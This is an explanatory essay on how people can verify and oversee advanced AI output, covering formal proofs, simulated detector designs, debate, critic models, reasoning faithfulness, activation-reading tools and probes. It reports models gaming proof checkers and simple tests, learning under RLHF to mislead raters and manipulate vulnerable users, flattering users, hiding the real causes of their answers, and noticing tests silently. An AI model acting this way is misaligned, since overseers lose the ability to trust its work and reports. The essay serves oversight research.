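On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, more than any mathematical community could read at once. They contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it thought the output worth posting for about one in eleven.

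OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. A proof assistant is very good at catching this kind of mistake, because a wrong sign stops a later step from matching.

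About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the code sometimes proves less than the paper claims. Xena counts about 38 cases out of 290 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which the author calls an impressive achievement but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, so people who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" were assuming too much.

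The three withdrawals don't show how many errors remain in the rest. Roughly 400 manuscripts had no code, and readers had only had a day to look at them. OpenAI warned in notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." In mid-November Xena's author expected the papers with code to pass his tests, but nobody had run them systematically yet.

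### A false proof that passed two checkers

The kernel can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer.

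de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel dropped certain parts before checking them. A badly formed expression in one of those parts could lead to a proof of "false", and in standard logic anything follows from a false statement. Nanoda did check those parts, but it had an unrelated bug elsewhere, and the proof happened to use an expression that got past both. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week earlier, but the proof had passed an older version.

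Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report. Kumar thinks the proof fit both bugs by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. If it had, the overseer would have to ask whether the model was exploiting the checker on purpose.

The logician Lawrence Paulson used the episode to question the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compares them to a spare car on a trailer that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker had stopped a false proof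 in ordinary use. But an AI trained to get proofs accepted is also, in effect, searching for such bugs, so de Moura's evidence seems more relevant to AI-generated proofs.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, is the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency, which means it cannot accept a proof of "false" if standard set theory is sound. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche could still fail if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug. The developers therefore made a Rust version, which is unlikely to share the same bug. Running both gives an overseer dissimilar checks, which are hard to find for language models.

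### Detector designs that only a simulation could test

Most results in science and engineering can't be proved in Lean, so they have to be tested by experiment or simulation. The physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari tested designs for gravitational-wave detectors this way. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by splitting a laser beam and sending the halves down two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave stretches one arm while squeezing the other, which changes how the two halves of the beam recombine.

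In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) calculate that ten optical elements can form more than 100 million different layouts, which is too many to try one at a time. The researchers started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can imitate a huge range of layouts, because a mirror that lets all the light through has no effect. Their optimisation program, Urania, could so change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers. It ran 1,000 searches at a time, scored each design in a simulator, and removed parts that made no difference. The project used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

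In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025), Adhikari called the designs "alien things" with no sense of symmetry or beauty, and said they were too complicated for people to comprehend. He added that he would have dismissed one of them if a student had brought it to him.

Besides their appearance, there was good reason to doubt the designs because an optimiser finds whatever scores well in the simulator, including designs that exploit what the simulator leaves out. Krenn and colleagues noticed that when they measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program often returned pathological designs, which presumably did well only at those frequencies. They therefore used 100 frequencies, and they also penalised designs that needed unrealistically strong light in any component.

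They also compared the new designs with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors. Voyager was not designed for the specific frequency ranges they cared about, so they first tuned more than 50 of its settings for each range. Any remaining advantage had to come from the new layout.

| Target | Frequency range | Best gain over original Voyager | Best gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
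| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars during and after a merger | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

The second row shows why the tuning was necessary. Without it, the new layout would have got credit for a 9.5-fold improvement, even though human engineers could have achieved most of it by adjusting the old layout.

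These are the largest gains within each range, and the averages are smaller. The average gain for neutron stars was a factor of 4.1. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect mergers 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space. That is roughly how the researchers get their estimate of 68.7 times as many observed mergers. A later abstract of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* gives a lower figure of up to 50 times the volume.

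The best designs had looked like a mess, but the researchers then figured out how they worked. Most of the designs they studied replaced LIGO's single laser with two weaker ones, which shine into the arms from their far ends. One design used two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. The light from the arms meets at the corner and leaves in two directions. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, but the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign in both. A mirror across one output can therefore send its light back so that the laser light cancels and the signals add.

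Another trick took months to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. Adhikari's team realised that the ring probably used a principle for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Finding a precedent for part of the new design helped the physicists take it seriously.

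The study appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025. Nobody has built one of these detectors, so all the gains are simulated. The simulations include the main kinds of quantum and laser noise, and the researchers analysed heat separately. But a real machine might have problems that no one put into the simulator, and this is more likely with an unfamiliar layout.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

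In *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, Krenn says that machines can now find superhuman solutions and that the human task is to understand them. Physicists had to reverse-engineer the detectors by hand. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract new ideas directly from a neural network and teach them to people, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

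They began with positions in which AlphaZero strongly preferred one line of play to another. For each pair of lines, they recorded the network's activations along the preferred line (z⁺) and the rejected one (z⁻), then looked for a direction v in the activations such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for as many pairs as possible, while keeping most of v's entries at zero. If one direction consistently separates good lines from bad ones in a set of similar positions, it may represent an idea that AlphaZero uses to choose its moves.

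Most such directions are useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They tested for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct a direction better from AlphaZero's own games than from games between humans. They tested whether an idea was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on a few positions that illustrated it, then checking whether this version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. The second test let them check whether the examples conveyed the idea before asking a grandmaster to study them.

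Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, then took part in a three-stage study. They first solved puzzles based on the ideas without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four scored higher in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

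The study had only four participants. It also had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. A correct answer was defined as the move AlphaZero chose. The players may therefore have learned to predict its moves without learning why those moves are good, and they would have picked up its mistakes as readily as its insights. A better test would be whether they won more games in positions where the ideas applied. Still, the study gives some evidence that well-chosen examples can teach people an idea that has no name.

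### Using one model to criticise another

A strong program can verify the answer to a chess puzzle, but when an AI system writes a legal analysis or a long piece of software, the overseer may have neither an answer to compare it with nor the time to examine everything. A second model can look for faults, which are often easier to confirm than to find. For example, a programmer can quickly confirm that a check is missing on line 4,000 once the model points it out, even if they would never have noticed it themselves.

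In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code and describe them, then used the results to train a critic model called CriticGPT. For bugs that occurred naturally, human raters preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it made fewer of these false reports than it did alone, so the combination was better than leaving the review to the model.

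A critic can miss the same faults as the system it reviews. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review. ChatGPT helped to verify the internal model's work, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the ten proofs were likely to be correct, but a proof it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

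### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honest debaters would tend to win. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole argument, because each debater can point the judge to the weakest part of the other's case.

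The best early results for debate came from questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), let the debaters support their answers with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer in 88 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent without help, and language model judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. The debaters had information that the judge lacked, which is a simpler case than having greater ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic questions with no hidden text and found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

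In the 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with strong views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims on the subject. Participants were about 10 percent more accurate after watching a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one side. People who held mainstream views gained more than sceptics.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in several games and measured the difference in strength with Elo ratings, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger of two chess players should score about 91 percent. At that gap, the researchers estimated that oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in debate, but only 10 percent of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code. Debate seems to remain more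 reliable than some alternatives as the gap grows, but it can't be the only safeguard if it fails about half the time.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on an honest debater being able to point out the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail when a dishonest debater presents an argument with so many steps that nobody, not even that debater, can find the false step.

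Suppose Alice claims in a debate that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides all its possible factors into a million ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, runs a standard test and discovers that the number isn't prime, so at least one range must contain a factor, but the test doesn't reveal which one. Finding that range might take Bob about as much work as factoring the number, which could take longer than anyone can wait. If the judge can't run Bob's test and can only examine one small range, Alice looks just as convincing as an honest debater would.

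Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to identify the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of containing no factor. To beat him, Alice would need to know where the factor is, and she doesn't know either.

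The researchers prove that an honest debater can win in this way without much more computing power than the opponent, provided that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Alice's argument is not stable. If her number were prime, every range would have a probability of 1, and Bob's estimates would each be wrong by only a millionth, too little for her to exploit. She would need a different argument, such as one of the short certificates that mathematicians use to prove that a number is prime.

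The new method stops dishonest debaters from hiding flaws, but honest debaters must find stable arguments. They can do this for prime numbers, but nobody knows how often they could for the questions overseers care about most, such as whether a complex plan is safe. The theorem also assumes ideal debaters, and language models may not argue that well.

### When training rewards convincing answers

Developers often train language models by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the answers those people prefer, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People can only reward what looks right to them. On hard tasks, a model may therefore get more reward by becoming convincing than by becoming correct.

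In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. They compared answers from before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training made people approve more of the answers without making more of them correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, they had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

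With an hour instead of ten minutes, people might have caught many of these mistakes. But overseers who review thousands of outputs may have even less than ten minutes for each.

Later work found the same problem in other settings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a spot check of average conversations would have missed the manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training that kept flattery under control.

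Training can also make correct answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a "helpful" model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could verify. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the weaker model learned to spot them. People under time pressure then judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately. But it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, so developers who want checkable answers may have to accept less accurate ones.

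These results seem to conflict with those of Khan and colleagues, who found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This is probably because Wen's models had no opponent, whereas in a debate, a persuasive debater arguing for a false answer faces an equally persuasive critic who can quote the text. An overseer who has to rely on a model's explanation should therefore at least get another model to argue against it.

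### Is passing the test enough?

Some people think an overseer who has validated a result doesn't need to understand it. The best argument for this view is that people often rely on validated results they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. No mathematician can personally verify every theorem they use, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck". A Lean certificate is a better reason to believe a theorem than the author's reputation or a feeling of understanding, which Wen's models had learned to produce in people who were being misled.

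In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority and he won't know they are true until he has convinced himself. He thinks mathematicians develop their intuition by trying to refute things. For example, someone who hears that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice will try to picture a third crossing, fail, and see why the claim is true. Friedman once watched a famous mathematician do in a single conversation what had taken Friedman and his adviser months, and he attributes this to the mathematician's years of such practice.

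His argument is partly about what makes mathematics worthwhile, and an overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true could ignore that part. But it is also practical, because somebody has to decide whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe the right groups, and Lean can't do that. If mathematicians stopped developing their own understanding because certificates were enough, fewer of them could tell what the certificates were about.

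The strongest argument for understanding a result is that a test covers only what somebody thought to include. Physicists who know why the two-laser detector works, and not just that it scores well in the simulator, can predict which defects in a real mirror would ruin it and can use the same trick in layouts that Urania never tried.

How much an explanation matters depends on how much the test leaves out. A correct formal statement leaves out very little of what people want from a theorem, so validation is usually enough to rely on it. A simulation of a detector leaves out more, so engineers would want an explanation before spending a billion dollars on construction. Nobody can list in advance all the possible side effects of an AI agent's plan to reorganise a company's network. If the plan passes every test but no one can explain why it works, the company should try it first on a part of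 the network that it could lose without serious harm and knows how to restore.

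## What the system says and what its internal activity shows

When nobody can explain why an AI agent's plan works, an overseer can read what the agent wrote while planning, ask it about the plan afterwards, or examine its activations. If the agent's words reflect how it reached its decision, they might show that it expected part of the plan to fail, which a test of the plan might never reveal.

### What a chain of thought can leave out

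A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it has to write something. Reasoning text lets it do more, because the model can read back its earlier steps and continue from them. The text can therefore be part of the computation, like the written working in a long sum. An overseer reading it may find a mistake or a forbidden plan before the agent acts.

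A model can reach an answer in a way that its written reasoning doesn't show. Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes two tests of this. Some researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and models often gave the same answer anyway. Others put a misleading hint in the prompt, and models followed it without mentioning it.

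Hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. An investigating agent edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses, and checked whether the behaviour became less common. In one case, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times in 30, about as often as it would by choosing at random.

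In another case, the reasoning left out the cause. A user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking version appeared only 3 times. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request. The researchers selected these examples and did not measure how common such cases are.

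Reasoning can be correct and still have no effect on the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a mathematics problem on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 but answered 48. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer during training.

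A common reply is that the model didn't need to reason in writing in experiments like these, because copying a hinted answer or picking the first item on a list takes very little computation. An agent that breaks into a network through dozens of dependent steps has to keep track of them somewhere, and its written reasoning is the most convenient place. Results from Karvonen and colleagues give this some support. They had another model read transcripts and predict which prompt edits would change Qwen3-8B's behaviour. The predicting model's AUROC was 0.87 when the transcripts included reasoning and 0.81 when they didn't, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of behaviours were different.

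The reply seems right for long tasks, but it covers less as models learn to do more without writing. It also assumes that people can read what the model writes.

### "Vantage", "illusions" and "marinade"

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a paper on training models not to scheme. It included reasoning text from OpenAI's o3 that nobody could fully interpret. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage: "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

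These words appear too often to be rare slips. Commenters on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* cite figures from the anti-scheming paper and later OpenAI reports. On a set of graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in ordinary web text. For a word that people write once in ten million words, that would mean six times in every thousand. In alignment tests, "Redwood", perhaps a reference to the safety organisation Redwood Research, appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. A later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote 0.55 percent of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. Apollo found that these foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them.

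One explanation is that the words are shorthand. In another passage, o3 wrote that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might read its reasoning. A word could start with a slightly unusual meaning like this and drift further during training. In the comments on 1a3orn's essay, the researcher Jozdien points out that DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in one language and saw a slight drop in performance. Mixing languages may therefore have helped R1 a little.

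Another explanation is that reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing. Meta saw a version of this when it trained a coding model. Gibberish became less common at first because it usually lowered the reward, but it could increase later when a few garbled attempts succeeded.

The words could also be filler that has no meaning but still helps the model. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and a stretch of nonsense might help it get out of a repetitive line of thought.

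An overseer could compare these explanations by editing the reasoning, letting the model continue from the edited text, and measuring its accuracy.

| Explanation | Delete the odd words | Replace them with the same number of neutral tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls a lot | Accuracy falls a lot |
| Leftover habit | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Useful filler | Accuracy falls | Little change |

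The model has never had to work from text with the odd words removed, so its accuracy might fall just because the edited text is unfamiliar. To control for this, the overseer could delete an equal number of unimportant ordinary words from other transcripts. Jozdien expected deleting the odd words to hurt performance, but not by much.

1a3orn also suggests checking whether the odd words follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as words in human languages do. Under this law, a word's frequency falls predictably with its rank. This is a weaker test because even random typing can produce a similar pattern.

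Different odd passages may also have different causes. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* who worked on the anti-scheming paper says that the long repetitive loops came almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after it had trained o3 to solve problems. Before that, o3 used words in changed senses but rarely got stuck repeating them. So the loops look like habit, and the changed senses more like shorthand. An experiment that deleted both at once would average their effects and wouldn't show what either one does.

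Commenters disagree about whether other models would develop the same language. Some note that models from many other companies write much more readable reasoning, and blame the language on something particular to OpenAI's training. Others suspect that those companies trained their models to write readably, which would hide the tendency even if it were common.

The odd words were more common on science questions than in tests for scheming, whereas we would expect the opposite if the model were using them to hide its plans. An overseer should treat an unreadable passage as missing evidence and check whether the readable parts are enough to explain what the model did next.

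### Asking the model afterwards

If the reasoning is missing or unclear, the overseer can ask the model why it acted that way. Karvonen and colleagues tested how models answer this kind of question, using multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured answer B. For each model, they took 150 cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer and 150 in which the model would have given the same answer without it, then asked the model why it had chosen that answer. They also fine-tuned copies of each model to explain their own behaviour.

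| Model | Blamed the hint when it had changed the answer | Blamed the hint when it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, fine-tuned | 70% | 29% |

The larger model seldom admitted using the hint, but it was about 13 times as likely to do so when the hint had mattered as when it had not. Fine-tuning made admissions more common, so an overseer who only counted them would have thought the training had worked, but they also became much less informative. The smaller model's admissions became worthless as evidence, because it reported using the hint just as often when the hint had made no difference.

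The wording of the question also matters. A system can answer "Why did you do that?" with a plausible story, and "Did you do it because of the deadline?" gives it one to agree with. Models that the researchers trained on a narrower question, whether the answer would change without the hint, generally did better than models trained to give open explanations. That question has a definite answer, which the overseer can check by removing the hint.

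A follow-up question also lets the model reread the whole conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model asked whether a conversation was a test may notice clues it hadn't connected at the time. Its answer would then be correct about the conversation but wrong about what had influenced its behaviour.

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. An overseer could test a model the same way, by changing its earlier answer in the transcript and asking it to explain the choice. If the model defends an answer it never gave, its other explanations deserve less trust.

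### Are these statements testimony?

Petruzella distinguishes an *informant*, whose claims we can question and correct, from a mere source of information such as a thermometer. On most subjects, people treat AI models as informants by arguing with them, accepting their retractions, and taking notice when they express uncertainty. Petruzella thinks we should therefore also evaluate models' statements about their inner states fairly, though we need not believe them.

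People can usually tell us something useful about their own reasons because they know something an observer doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have this advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same data the other had learned from. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did itself. This suggests that the models relied on what they had learned from the data and had no special access to their own workings. But both models are small, and earlier studies had mixed results.

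People can often report what they were paying attention to during a task, but they may have to guess why they made a decision. Psychologists separate these two kinds of self-report, and overseers could do the same with AI. For example, an agent's statement that it had read a rule is easier to check, and probably more useful, than its statement that it broke the rule by accident. So Petruzella can be right that we should listen to models, even if we often end up giving little weight to their explanations.

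### Natural language autoencoders

A tool that reads activations doesn't depend on the model's willingness to answer honestly. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, takes the activations at one layer for one token and produces a few short passages of English about them. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns the activations into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activations from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

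‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with more reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the objective as 1 − cos(ĥ, h), which comes to the same thing if both lists have length 1, since the squared distance is then 2(1 − cos(ĥ, h)).

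This objective does not require readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each token. During the main training, they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. Some early runs without the initial training on summaries produced garbled text even though their scores improved.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

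FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The Claude NLAs started with an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 and ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the next, the NLA's description referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the mouse version. This is evidence that the description captured something that influenced the poem.

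NLAs can also pick up signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the NLA's description of any token referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged.

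### When the description is wrong

NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean history, one produced the title of a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. NLAs also sometimes copy sentences from the visible text, since this can help the reconstructor.

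Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a set of activations, and that the description may still be wrong about what they do. They imagine describing activations as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adding either that the model is deciding to soften bad news or that it is estimating the reader's social class. If the part about the words already gives the reconstructor what it needs, both versions can score about equally well.

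The Anthropic researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. This is only weak support for the method, because the effect was noisy and all the claims were about the input text. Nobody can check a claim about a model's motives against the input in the same way. The steering experiments are better evidence. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, the model's behaviour changed as expected, but this doesn't show whether the activations represented a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer.

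It is also unclear whether more training makes the inventions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of invention stayed roughly constant, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased. Chen limited the increase by replacing the reconstructor's single guess with a model of all the activations that would fit a description, and using that model to train the verbaliser. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague.

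Even accurate descriptions of a model's internal activity may not explain why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues studied a case in which Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They gave another model transcripts of many such cases and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, or to two other tools that read activations, did not improve the second model's predictions. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

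These tools had done well at finding traits that researchers planted by fine-tuning. A planted trait can show up as a concept that nothing in the conversation accounts for, such as a secret word. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was picking it out. NLAs are therefore more promising for finding something missing from the transcript than for choosing between causes already in it.

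### Activation oracles

With an NLA, an overseer has to hope that the description covers the subject of interest. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, they changed the oracle's own activations h to

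h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the list taken from the model under study. The scaling gives the added list the same length as h, so that it neither swamps the oracle's activations nor gets lost among them.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. When a model gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it, the oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool for reading internal activity. When a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier tool scored 52 percent.

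Questioning an oracle has the same weakness as asking the system a follow-up question, because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that simple wording changes moved the scores by up to about 10 percentage points. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An overseer should ask the same question about activations from unrelated, harmless conversations. If the oracle gives the same suspicious answer there, it probably came from the question.

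### Probes

A *probe* is a much simpler tool that tests activations for one concept. To build one for deception, researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive statements and fit a formula such as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. For example, if h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, then w · h + b is 1.5 and p is about 0.82.

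A probe returns only a number, so it can't produce a false explanation. It can still respond to the wrong thing, such as a formal tone that happened to be more common in the deceptive examples. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every token, whereas an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes and becomes impractical on transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The main limitation of probes for unprecedented outputs is that someone has to choose the concept in advance. A probe for deception might miss an agent that was deleting logs for speed, and nobody can train a probe for an aim they haven't thought of. An NLA could produce a word the overseer hadn't expected. The overseer can run an NLA on a sample of tokens, look for recurring themes, and then build a probe to search the remaining transcripts for one of them.

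### When the words and the activations agree or conflict

Suppose an agent writes that it deleted a file to save space, and the NLA's description of its activations at that point also mentions saving space. The description may only reflect what the agent had just written. The agreement is stronger evidence if the activations come from before the agent gave its reason, and stronger still if a third kind of evidence supports the same reason.

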